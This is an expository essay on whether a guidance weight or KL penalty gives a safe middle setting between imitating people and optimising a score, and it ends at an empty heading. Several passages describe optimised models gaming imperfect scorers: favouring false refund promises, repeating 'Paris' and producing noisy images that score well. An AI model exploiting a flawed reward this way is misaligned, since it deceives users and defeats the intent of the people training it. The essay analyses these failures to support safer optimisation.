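# Whether a tunable guidance weight offers a safe middle setting between imitation and optimization

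## What a guidance weight does to an imitator

A machine-learning model can learn to predict what people do next. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, some game-playing models learn to guess the move a person of a given strength would make, and some driving models learn from recordings of human drivers. Sampling from such a model's predictions gives an imitator, which does roughly what people do, about as often as they do it, including their mistakes. Engineers usually want something better, so they add a score, a number that is high when an output looks good, and push the imitator toward high-scoring outputs.

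A large family of methods uses a single number, the guidance weight, to set how strongly they push an imitator toward high-scoring outputs. At zero, the imitator is unchanged. At very large values, it produces whatever scores highest, as an optimizer would. Can one number really control how hard a human-like predictor optimizes, and is there a value in between that is high enough to be useful but low enough to keep the risk of a terrible outcome within known bounds?

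Some notation first. Let x stand for an output (a text, a chess move, a stretch of driving). The base distribution p(x) is the imitator's probability of producing x, and r(x) is the score. The tilted distribution with guidance weight w is

p_w(x) = p(x) · exp(w · r(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Comparing two outputs a and b makes Z cancel:

p_w(a) / p_w(b) = p(a) / p(b) · exp(w · (r(a) − r(b)))

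The tilt multiplies the imitator's odds between two outputs by an exponential of the gap in score. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if the scores are equal, the odds don't change at any weight. An output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero however high its score.

### Three routes to the same distribution

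One route comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) started with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, and added a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows, say, a corgi. To get corgis, they steered the model toward p(x) · p(corgi | x)^w, which is the base distribution times the likelihood of the label raised to the power w, the guidance weight. The same method can be applied in other domains by replacing "corgi" with "good outcome".

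The second route multiplies the base distribution by an exponentiated reward, as in the definition above. The first route is the special case where r(x) = log p(good | x), because exp(w · r(x)) then equals p(good | x)^w.

The third looks different. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning a language model on people's preferences, nobody multiplies distributions together. The trainer looks for a policy q (a distribution over outputs) that maximizes

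E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where E_q means the average over outputs drawn from q. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], measures how far q has moved from the base. For each output that q produces, take the logarithm of how many times likelier q makes it than p does, then average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β is a price: how much reward a nat of departure costs.

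The best q for this objective is again the tilted distribution. Set w = 1/β. Taking logarithms in the definition of p_w and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · log(p_w(x)/p(x)) + β · log Z

Substitute that into the objective and the p(x) terms cancel:

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p_w)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive and equals zero only when q = p_w, which completes the proof. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives nearly the same proof. A penalty of 0.1 per nat therefore corresponds to a guidance weight of 10, and halving the penalty doubles the weight.

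*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces this result through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning around 2010 to the language-model literature, which "largely rediscovered" it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the imitator as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) considers a version that needs no training. It draws many samples from the base and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(w · r(x)). As the number of samples grows, the distribution of the pick approaches the tilted distribution.

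All of this describes the target, which real samplers and training runs can miss. Jiao and colleagues note that the usual image-guidance method misses it.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give a reason to penalize KL divergence rather than some other distance. Within a broad class of divergences, only KL (up to a constant factor) ensures that when a problem splits into two unrelated parts, the solution splits the same way, with no spurious link between them. They add that this argument does not apply when the parts interact, for example through a shared constraint or a network. In those cases, the exponential tilt is a modelling choice like any other.

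Notation for the guidance weight is inconsistent across the literature. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the weight itself, which it calls optimization pressure, so its β is the reciprocal of the β above. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) measures its weight w from a model already conditioned on the label. Its w corresponds to a weight of w + 1 on an imitator without that conditioning, so w = 0 there is a weight of 1 in this section.

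### Zero, one and infinity

At w = 0 the exponential equals one everywhere, so the tilted distribution is the same as the imitator's. As w grows without limit, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output among those the imitator can produce. If several outputs tie, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the imitator.

If the score is log p(good | x) and those probabilities are right, the tilted distribution at w = 1 is p(x) · p(good | x) / Z. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of what people do when things turn out well, so it leaves out failures in the right proportion without going beyond human behaviour. *Cola2* (2026) explains, for guided generation, that weights below one underweight the evidence and weights above one overweight it. At w = 2, the formula treats one judgment of "good" as if two independent judges had made it.

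A weight of one is a natural middle setting if the score is a calibrated log-likelihood, but most scores are not. McAlinn and Takanashi show that a tilt is ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if the score is a log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant that does not vary between the options. One can always subtract a constant until every score is negative and call exp(r) the probability of some event, but then someone should check that outputs with a score of −1 are good 37% of the time, and usually nobody has. Without a likelihood to fix the scale, a person has to choose and calibrate the weight. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) points out that multiplying a loss by a positive constant leaves its best option unchanged but changes the tilted distribution.

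Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) work through an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Reward models for chatbots usually learn from pairwise comparisons, so the difference in reward between two replies represents the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Suppose one reply beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference was already decent, hardly anyone would care which of the two they got. Yet at w = 1, tilting by the raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second reply by about 10, while tilting by the log-probability of beating the reference, also at w = 1, multiplies them by only 1.01.

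Even with the right kind of score, the setting that theory recommends, w = 1, can be too weak. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional image model toward corgis with a weight of 1, the pictures were unconvincing. More generally, at that weight, their classifier gave the desired classes a probability of around 50% on images that did not look like them. At a weight of 10, the images matched the class much more consistently but were less varied. Either the classifier's probabilities or the sampler was inaccurate.

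### Three replies to a complaint

Suppose an imitator of customer-service staff can answer a complaint in three ways: with a standard apology, a careful fix of the problem, or a promise of a refund that the company will not pay. The score predicts how pleased the customer will be on reading the reply. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Score r | w = 0 (the imitator) | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
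| Standard apology | 0 | 70% | 44.8% | 0.3% |
| Careful fix | 1 | 29% | 50.5% | 16.3% |
| False promise | 2 | 1% | 4.7% | 83.4% |

For w = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.700, 0.788 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.562, gives the column. For w = 5, the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000.

The KL divergence from the w = 1 policy to the imitator is

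0.448 · log(0.448/0.70) + 0.505 · log(0.505/0.29) + 0.047 · log(0.047/0.01) ≈ 0.15 nats

At w = 5, the same sum is 3.58 nats. Its maximum is log 100, or 4.61 nats, for a policy that always makes the false promise.

At w = 1, the imitator has improved in that careful fixes are now its most common reply, but false promises have risen from one in a hundred replies to nearly one in twenty. Careful fixes peak at 63% of replies around w = 2.1, where false promises already make up 18%. By w = 5, the average score has risen from 0.31 to 1.83, and five in six customers receive a false promise.

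The example also shows that the effect of w = 1 depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores were 0, 5 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the ranking would be the same, but w = 1 would produce the last column of the table. Now suppose that customers were satisfied 14%, 37% and 100% of the time after these three replies (the logarithms of those figures differ by about one at each step, like the original scores). Then the w = 1 column would be exactly the mix of replies found in conversations that ended with a satisfied customer. That mix would still include the false promises, because customer satisfaction was the wrong target.

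### What "safe middle" could mean

People who hope for a safe middle setting may be hoping for rather different things.

They may want a limit on the probability of bad acts. How much protection an imitator's good habits give here depends on the weight and on the size of the scorer's mistakes. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a stripped-down case in which bad outputs have a small total probability ε under the base model, and the scorer wrongly rates them higher than the good output by a margin γ. The tilted probability of a bad output is then

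ε · exp(wγ) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(wγ))

and it passes one half at w = (1/γ) · log((1 − ε)/ε). With a margin of 1 and bad outputs at one in a thousand, that happens at w = 6.9. If they are one in a million, it happens at 13.8. Making the bad act a thousand times rarer only doubles the weight one can afford. The formula does give a bound, and a usable one at small weights, but whoever sets the weight has to know ε and γ. Ordinary samples from the imitator will hardly reveal either, since the scorer is right about nearly all of them.

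People who set a guidance weight may want human-like conduct, which is a stronger demand than harmlessness. A tuned chess player could be harmless and still play unlike any person. KL divergence is the obvious measure of this difference, and the gap between 0.15 and 3.58 nats does capture part of what the table above shows. But KL divergence is an average over what the tuned policy does.

Or they may want a predictable response to the setting, so that a small change in the weight changes behaviour only a little and a weight that worked on one task has a similar effect on the next. The average score never falls as w rises, which follows from a convexity result that Dymetman proves, but there is no such guarantee for anything the score leaves out. The best weight also depends on the quality of the scorer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, paired a model that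 answers multiple-choice science questions with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. When they left the model's own probabilities unchanged and excluded negative weights, the best weight dropped to zero once the scorer was right 40% of the time or less, which is roughly the rate of random guessing on those questions.

A moderate weight might deliver any one of these without the others. There are three main objections to relying on it. First, tilting turns modest differences in score into exponential differences in probability, so behaviour concentrates on a few extreme outputs even at weights that sound mild. Second, the same weight can leave one imitator almost unchanged and transform another, so it does not measure distance from imitation. Third, if a higher weight wins games, customers or contracts, competition will push people to raise it regardless of what value would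 have been safe.

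## The case that a moderate weight gives useful and limited optimization

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, looked for something between imitation and maximization in the Arbital essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He proposed that a person carry out a task in a way that is easy to imitate, and that a machine learn to imitate it. His proposal uses no guidance weight, but people who defend a moderate weight have the same goal of a capable machine that keeps most of the safety of copying people.

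Pure imitation is appealing because the machine "never does anything you wouldn't do", as Christiano put it in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would. But this holds only if the machine can copy well. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses. A robot can fail just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. Anyone would want the robot to stack them slowly, but by many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to fail every time. Under KL divergence, for example, a robot that always fails is log 20, or about 3 nats, away from the person, while a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly is infinitely far away, because the person never does that.

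The obvious alternative is to have the robot maximize a rater's score. Christiano thought this was a sensible fallback, but he worried about systems with uneven abilities. Such a system may be able to manipulate a person but not yet imitate one.

In the halfway scheme, a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both attempt the task, and a second AI, Eva, guesses who did what. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy him. The scheme works if both can do the task in ways that Eva can't tell apart. It fails if, for example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Nothing rewards Arthur for results in the world, so all the optimization happens in Hugh's choices. Christiano hoped that this would make people less worried about a fundamental trade-off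 between flexibility and safety. However, the scheme takes a lot of human work, because Hugh has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adapt to them.

Scoring favors some of the things people already do over others, and the guidance weight limits how strongly it favors them. Nobody has to change how they work.

### The imitator as a prior

Without a KL penalty, training pushes a language model toward the infinite-weight extreme, where only the highest-scoring text is left. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they would not want a model that writes only that text even if the scorer judged perfectly. Researchers have seen the resulting repetitive and less fluent writing in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper, describes a model that got a reward of 1 for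 any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for anything else. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could, although one mention in any sentence would have earned the full reward.

With a KL penalty, the trainer is updating a prior, so the reward no longer has to describe everything about good text. The reward can favour polite replies while the imitator supplies grammar, general knowledge and ordinary variety. Someone who wants a chatbot that never curses can take the imitator, throw away every text containing a curse word, and keep the relative odds of all the others. Korbak and colleagues also argue that the usual training works because of the prior, not the reward maximization. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that aim at a similar target distribution get comparable results.

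On this reading, the guidance weight is the strength of the evidence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, prefer to limit it because many rewards make sense only up to a point. For example, a trainer who wants pictures of cats does not want the picture that maximizes a cat detector's confidence, because it may not look like a cat at all. They also recommend a bounded reward, since the bound limits how far the update can go.

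Some people dispute that there is a principled reason to stay near the imitator. Korbak wrote in the forum version that KL penalties "aren't a hack", but a commenter replied that they feel like one. The commenter argued that if variety matters, designers should include it in the reward and then optimize what they care about. Another commenter answered that this assumes feedback good enough to optimize, even for a goal like telling the truth. If such feedback never arrives, staying close to existing data is an important protection.

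The second commenter has the stronger argument for any scorer that makes mistakes, but the case for a middle weight depends on those mistakes. If a score fully captured what people wanted, including variety, there would be no safety reason to stop short of maximizing it. The Bayesian argument also doesn't show where to stop, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on choosing settings like the KL coefficient.

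### How far to trust the score

Alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen has proposed finding the middle setting by having an agent know how reliable its representation of the goal is and limit its optimization accordingly.

Gillen asks the reader to picture all the plans an agent might follow, lined up by estimated value. A plan near the top is there partly because it is good and partly because the estimate is too high, and the error tends to grow toward the top. An agent that always takes the top plan therefore selects for error. Soft optimization means choosing at random among the better plans instead, which gives up some value and picks up less error. (A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the base distribution, is the best-known version.)

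Gillen measures the scorer's reliability by using held-out data on ordinary human plans to set a limit on its average error. If the agent's policy makes no plan more than k times as likely as it was under the human distribution, the scorer's average error on the agent's plans is at most k times that limit. The agent then considers every set of true values consistent with this larger limit and adopts the policy that does best in the worst case. A more reliable scorer leads to a larger k, and so to stronger optimization.

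In *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), Gillen's team at AI Safety Camp argued that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true values doesn't need this kind of caution and should simply maximize. Suppose each score equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. The option with the highest score will usually be worse than its score, because its error is probably positive. But an agent that knows how the errors are distributed can correct every score before comparing them, and the option it picks will then be, on average, as good as expected.

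In practice, nobody has accurate beliefs about how wrong the score is. The options that score highest tend to lie where there is little data, so any correction rests on guesses, and the exact calculation is intractable. In a simulated example with predictable and erratic actions, the agent's estimated beliefs worked for the predictable actions, but the erratic ones still misled it. A moderate weight therefore helps protect against misjudging the score's error.

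### A ceiling on rare acts

An exponential tilt comes with a guarantee of the kind Gillen needs, and the proof is short. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Let A be any event, such as "the reply contains a threat", and let q be its probability under the imitator. Then

p_w(A) ≤ q · exp(wR)

By definition, p_w(A) is the sum of p(x) · exp(w · r(x)) over the outputs in A, divided by Z. No reward exceeds R, so the sum is at most q · exp(wR). Z is the average of exp(w · r(x)) under the imitator, and no reward is below 0, so Z is at least 1. Dividing by Z therefore can't increase the sum, and p_w(A) is also at most q · exp(wR).

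If R = 1 and w = 5, the tilted agent commits any act at most exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the imitator. If the imitator commits an act once in a million times, the tilted agent commits it at most about 148 times in a million, however badly the scorer misjudges it. The same ceiling covers threats, fraud and acts that nobody thought of, provided that the imitator almost never commits them, so nobody has to list the bad acts in advance.

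Rejection sampling shows why a moderate weight limits optimization. The procedure draws a reply from the imitator, keeps it with probability exp(w · (r(x) − R)), and otherwise draws again. The kept replies follow the tilted distribution exactly. With R = 1 and w = 5, even the worst-scoring reply has a 1 in 148 chance of being kept, so the procedure needs at most 148 draws on average. It can output a terrible act only if the imitator produces one in those draws.

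A larger exp(wR) therefore means more computation as well as more risk. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in hard cases, methods that learn by drawing samples from a model need a number of draws at least of the order of exp(R/β), or of the largest ratio between tuned and base probabilities if that is smaller. With R equal to 1, exact sampling takes little computation at w = 5, but at w = 20 the rejection procedure could need 485 million draws for a single reply.

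The proof also shows that for any harm measured by a non-negative number, the tilted agent's average is at most exp(wR) times the imitator's, so exp(wR) can serve as Gillen's k. If a scorer on a scale from 0 to 1 is off by 0.001 on average over the imitator's outputs, and an engineer will tolerate an average error of 0.1 over the tilted agent's outputs, then k can be 100 and w can be 4.6. A scorer ten times as accurate would allow a w of 6.9.

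The benefit of a moderate weight is easiest to calculate for pass/fail rewards, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses. An output earns 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 if not, so the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(w). The table below starts from an imitator that succeeds 10% of the time.

| Weight w | Success rate | Ceiling on a one-in-a-million act, any reward from 0 to 1 | Ceiling with this pass/fail reward |
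|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 23% | 2.7 in a million | 2.3 in a million |
| 2 | 45% | 7.4 in a million | 4.5 in a million |
| 5 | 94% | 148 in a million | 9.4 in a million |
| 10 | 99.96% | 22,026 in a million | 10 in a million |

At w = 5 the agent nearly always succeeds, and rare acts are still rare. The last column is so low because Z is now 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(w), not just "at least 1", so it grows along with the numerator. As w increases, the tilted distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the imitator restricted to its successes. Restricting the imitator to a tenth of its outputs can't make any of them more than ten times as likely. So with a pass/fail reward and an imitator that often passes, even a large weight has a limited effect on rare acts. If the imitator passes only once in a million attempts, a rare act could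 become up to a million times as likely.

*SAGE* (2026) proves a related theorem about rewards that only a small fraction s of the imitator's outputs earn. Tilting toward such a reward changes the probability of any event by at most (exp(wR) − 1) · s. If one output in 10,000 earns a reward, a weight of 5 with R = 1 changes no event's probability by more than 1.5 percentage points. A small enough weight therefore cannot make rare disasters or rare successes common. *SAGE* presents this as a drawback, because it means that this kind of training has little effect when successes are rare.

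If q is zero, the ceiling is zero at every weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the KL penalty rules out these zero-probability outputs in training. In this sense, Christiano's "never does anything you wouldn't do" still holds after tilting.

The guarantee that guidance cannot produce text the original model gives zero probability helps less than it seems to, because standard language models, as Dymetman notes, give every possible text some probability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers so improbable that ordinary sampling would effectively never find them, and training can raise them to noticeable levels without making anything possible that was strictly impossible before. Bad outputs can start out just as improbable. For real models, the protection comes from q, the original probability, being tiny, so it depends on the size of exp(wR), the factor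 by which guidance multiplies q.

### What the ceiling takes for granted

To limit how much the weight can multiply the risk, the reward needs a maximum and a minimum. Many learned reward models have neither, although a trainer can clip their output. An unbounded reward may also be tolerable if the imitator produces very high scores rarely enough. The objection that tilting concentrates behaviour on a few extreme outputs applies even to a bounded reward, because the limit on risk grows exponentially with the reward's range. If the range R is 10 instead of 1, a weight of 5 can multiply the risk by up to exp(50), which is too high a limit to be useful.

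Whoever sets the weight also has to know R, the range of scores. In the earlier customer-service example, scores ran from 0 to 2 and the imitator made false promises 1% of the time. At w = 1, the ceiling on the rate of false promises is 7.4%, and the true rate is 4.7%. The ceiling passes 100% at w = 2.3, so it gives no information at higher weights. A weight of 5 is comfortable in the table above but disastrous in that example. The range of scores is only twice as wide there, though the bad act was also more common to begin with. This is why people object that a weight does not measure distance from imitation.

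The base model itself, and not just the people it learned from, must almost never do the terrible thing. The dispute over whether an imitator rules out what people would never do is about this assumption. To be 95% confident that an act is rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples without a single instance. The ceiling also applies separately to each situation, so the relevant q is the one for the particular request. An act that is one in a million across ordinary conversations may be quite likely after one specific request.

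This argument assumes that the agent samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Rejection sampling does, but most developers train a new model or steer a sampler step by step, and both methods only approximate that distribution. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the target exactly, lowering the KL coefficient tends to move it toward a handful of passing outputs instead of toward the filtered model. If so, neither column of ceilings in the table describes the trained model. Evidence from guided diffusion models and tuned language models bears on how far these approximations are from the target.

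Finally, x has to be the agent's whole sequence of actions, and R has to be the limit on the total reward. If an engineer applies the weight to each step separately, with a reward of up to R per step, the multipliers compound, and ten steps can multiply a risk by exp(10wR). Randomness in the environment also matters. Liu (2026) explains in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the simple ceiling holds for text generation, where choosing a word fully determines what comes next, but fails when actions have random results.

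Suppose a gamble that people rarely take pays R half the time and otherwise puts the agent back where it started. The best KL-penalized policy takes the gamble about exp(wR/2) times as often as the imitator does, both at first and after every loss. Three losses followed by a fourth gamble are therefore about exp(2wR) times as likely as under the imitator, although the total reward never exceeds R. Liu proves a weaker guarantee for such settings. If an event has probability P under the tuned policy, its probability under the imitator must be at least roughly P raised to a power that grows with wR. If the power were 2, an act that the imitator commits once in a million times could reach one in a thousand, ignoring a further factor. This strengthens the objection about distance, because the same weight permits larger departures in a long, unpredictable task than in a single reply.

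The ceiling also applies to each attempt separately. At 1.5 in 10,000, a system that sends a million replies could commit the act about 150 times. That may be acceptable for rudeness but is not for anything irreversible.

These conditions don't cover who chooses w or whether they will leave it fixed. Gillen concedes that a cap of this kind limits capabilities in a way that people will be tempted to bypass. The temptation is strongest when a slightly higher weight looks harmless, and with R = 1, each extra unit of w raises the ceiling by a factor of only 2.7. The objection from competition is that people will keep raising w, not that the inequality is wrong.

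## The objection that tilting concentrates behaviour on a few extreme outputs

Critics of KL-penalized training often call it "mode-seeking", a term with two meanings. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one of several good ways to answer a question. The first meaning is that the fitted model covers only part of a varied target. For example, if the target has two peaks and the model can only form a single bell curve, minimizing the KL divergence from the model to the target fits the curve to one peak and misses the other. The term can also mean that the target itself has only one tall peak, so even a perfect fit would be narrow.

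In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a sufficiently flexible model to a target distribution with two peaks, and the model covered both. They blame much of the variety that language models lose in training on target distributions that are themselves narrow. Guided image samplers, and networks that cannot represent their target, can narrow the outputs further, but a narrow target would be a problem even with a perfect sampler.

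### From score gaps to probability ratios

A tilt multiplies the odds of output a against output b by exp(w · (r(a) − r(b))). Taking logarithms gives

log(p_w(a)/p_w(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + w · (r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the log-odds of a against b. Each extra unit of weight adds the difference in score to the log-odds, so the odds grow exponentially with the weight. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, which they describe as common, w is 1,000, and the output with the higher reward becomes exp(100), or more than 10^43, times as likely as the other.

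If the base favours b and the score favours a, the two are equally likely at

w = log(p(b)/p(a)) / (r(a) − r(b))

The policy favours the more common output below that weight and the higher-scoring one above it. In one of their simulations, a policy chose among 100 outputs with two high-reward peaks. The common peak had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1, and their base log-probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the switch at w = 1.9/0.25, or 7.6. As predicted, the trained policies favoured the common peak at w = 6.7 and the rare one at w = 10.

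Tilting doesn't change the relative odds of two outputs with equal rewards, so if the imitator gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the tilted distribution does too, at every weight.

Tilting does not always narrow behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the tilted distribution is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the base and the human responses. In the customer-service example, two independent replies from the imitator match 57% of the time. At w = 1, the match rate falls to 46% because the score favours a reply that the imitator underuses. At w = 5, it is 72%.

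### A one-in-a-million flaw

Suppose one possible reply has a base probability of one in a million, and a scorer mistakenly rates it 10 points above every other reply.

| Weight w | Share of replies with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 1.2 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

The behaviour changes abruptly even when the weight increases smoothly. The log-odds of the flaw start at −13.8 and rise by 10 for each unit of weight, so they reach zero, an even chance, at w = 1.38. If s is the flaw's share of replies, it grows at a rate of 10 · s · (1 − s) per unit of weight. This rate is tiny while s is tiny, but near the halfway point an extra 0.1 of weight raises the flaw's share by about 25 percentage points. The share climbs from 10% to 90% as w goes from 1.16 to 1.60.

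An engineer who tested 1,000 replies at w = 0.5 would have an 86% chance of never seeing the flaw. If the engineer then tripled the weight to w = 1.5, about three replies in four would have it. Someone who already knew about the flaw could predict this increase, provided the flaw was common enough to measure at lower weights. Its log-odds are about −3.8 at w = 1 and −1.8 at w = 1.2, and a straight line through those points correctly predicts a rate of 77% at w = 1.5.

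A better optimizer would not avoid the jump. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that, of all policies with the same average reward, the tilted distribution is the closest to the base in KL divergence. If exploiting a rare flaw raises the average with the least divergence from the base, the optimal policy exploits it.

Only the product of the gap and the weight matters, so a gap of 1 instead of 10 gives the same column of shares at weights ten times as high, from 5 to 20. Scorers also make mistakes of this kind. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes image models trained on a score for legible text. When asked for a storefront with a word on it, a model learned to produce noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds that scored well. In a toy problem from the paper, a large KL coefficient stopped the reward from rising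 and a small one caused severe collapse.

### What happened when models were trained

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random. It earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with KL coefficients from 0.001 up, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs the number was 1, which the base model produced more often.

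This result fits their theory less well than it seems to. The two answers earn equal rewards, so the exact target keeps the base model's odds between them. Training should have left a minority of 2s, and no run should have ended with only 2s. Something in the training process must have made the model's answers less varied than the target.

Their remedy changes the rewards. A trainer sets a reward threshold for good outputs and picks as an anchor the good output that the base model produces most often. Every other good output then gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus that cancels its lower base probability. In the target distribution, all good outputs are equally likely, and outputs below the threshold keep their usual tilt. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

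On open-ended chat, a smaller model was trained against one reward model and tested with another. The test score was 1.17 before training, 1.28 and 1.32 after two standard methods, and 1.45 and 1.60 after two versions of the remedy, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct ideas in ten answers was 4.0 before training, 3.9 and 4.0 after the standard methods, and 4.1 and 4.6 after the remedy. By that measure, the standard methods barely narrowed the model's answers. Another measure of diversity, based on differences in meaning, fell about equally under all four methods. In a search for drug molecules, the remedy raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 in one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 in another, but it did not do better at every setting of the multiplier on the score.

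### A feedback loop in training

One explanation for the extra narrowing has nothing to do with the tilt. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the practice of maximizing average reward. They analyse a model that chooses among fixed outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

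p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p_i is the current probability of outcome i and a_i is its reward minus the current average. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push, which makes it more common still.

In one test, an agent on a grid could reach two goals with equal rewards, one by 35 routes and the other by 7. An agent that chose a route at random would reach the first goal five times in six. The trained agent reached it almost every time, even though the trainers had added a bonus for random behaviour.

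Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective and that a KL penalty "merely opposes" it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the objective as indifferent, and prove that with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, every mix of correct answers is equally good under it. Once all of a model's answers are correct, every a_i is zero and exact training does not change the mix, so the loop weakens as errors disappear.

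Lochab and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to small samples. In a batch of eight replies, a correct answer with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing. When it does not appear, it loses probability to the answers that do. In their simulation, a single arbitrary answer came to dominate even when the correct answers started out equally likely.

This account explains the runs that ended in all 2s better than the shape of the target does. It also shows where Sinha and colleagues go too far. With any positive KL coefficient, the objective has exactly one best policy, the tilted distribution. If the imitator splits two equally rewarded answers 60 to 40, the penalty makes 60 to 40 the best split. Without the penalty, every split would score equally well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result in a model of training with an unreliable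 checker. Without a penalty, either good or bad answers take over completely, depending on whether the checker passes good answers more often than bad ones. With any positive penalty, the share of bad answers settles at a stable level in between. If the checker passes bad answers more often, that level approaches 100% as the penalty shrinks.

Sampling noise can also overwhelm a weak penalty. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with a KL penalty on three kinds of puzzle that have many valid answers, and it recovered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of those answers. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome currently appeared, recovery rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Their comparison does not include the untuned model, so some of the original narrowness may have come from the base model. Still, the feedback loop is a reason to keep the weight low, which makes the penalty strong.

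### How far the replies go

Some defenders of KL penalties reply that tilting never reduces an output's probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues on this basis that its penalties prevent mode collapse. The premise is true at any finite weight, but it does little to answer the objection, because the remaining probabilities can be tiny. In the flaw example at w = 2, all the ordinary replies have a combined probability of 0.2%.

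A bounded reward is a better defence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling on rare acts keeps a one-in-a-million flaw rare at w = 5. But a KL coefficient of 0.01 means a weight of 100, and at 0.001, a weight of 1,000, a score gap of just 0.014 would be enough to make the flaw as common as everything else combined. Bounding the reward therefore protects against rare flaws only when the weight is also moderate, and many trainers use larger weights.

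With a pass/fail reward, all passing outputs have the same score, so a higher weight can't favour one over another. GX-Chen and colleagues still count the result as collapse if the base model makes one passing answer much more likely than the rest. Keeping the base model's relative probabilities among passing answers is useful to someone who wants human-like behaviour, but it is a drawback when the checker passes bad answers too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) simulated such a checker in a setting where training without a KL penalty happened to suppress the wrong answers that passed. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 returned those answers to their share under the base model, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

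A concentrated policy may be a good one, provided its top-scoring output is good. Variety doesn't help someone who wants the answer to a sum or a billing error fixed. But if the top-scoring output is flawed, a concentrated policy repeats the same mistake to everyone, while an imitator's mistakes vary, so few people meet any particular one. The repetition also makes the mistake easier to catch. At w = 2 almost any test reply would contain the flaw, whereas at w = 1 a tester reading 20 replies would probably miss it.

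### Changing the target

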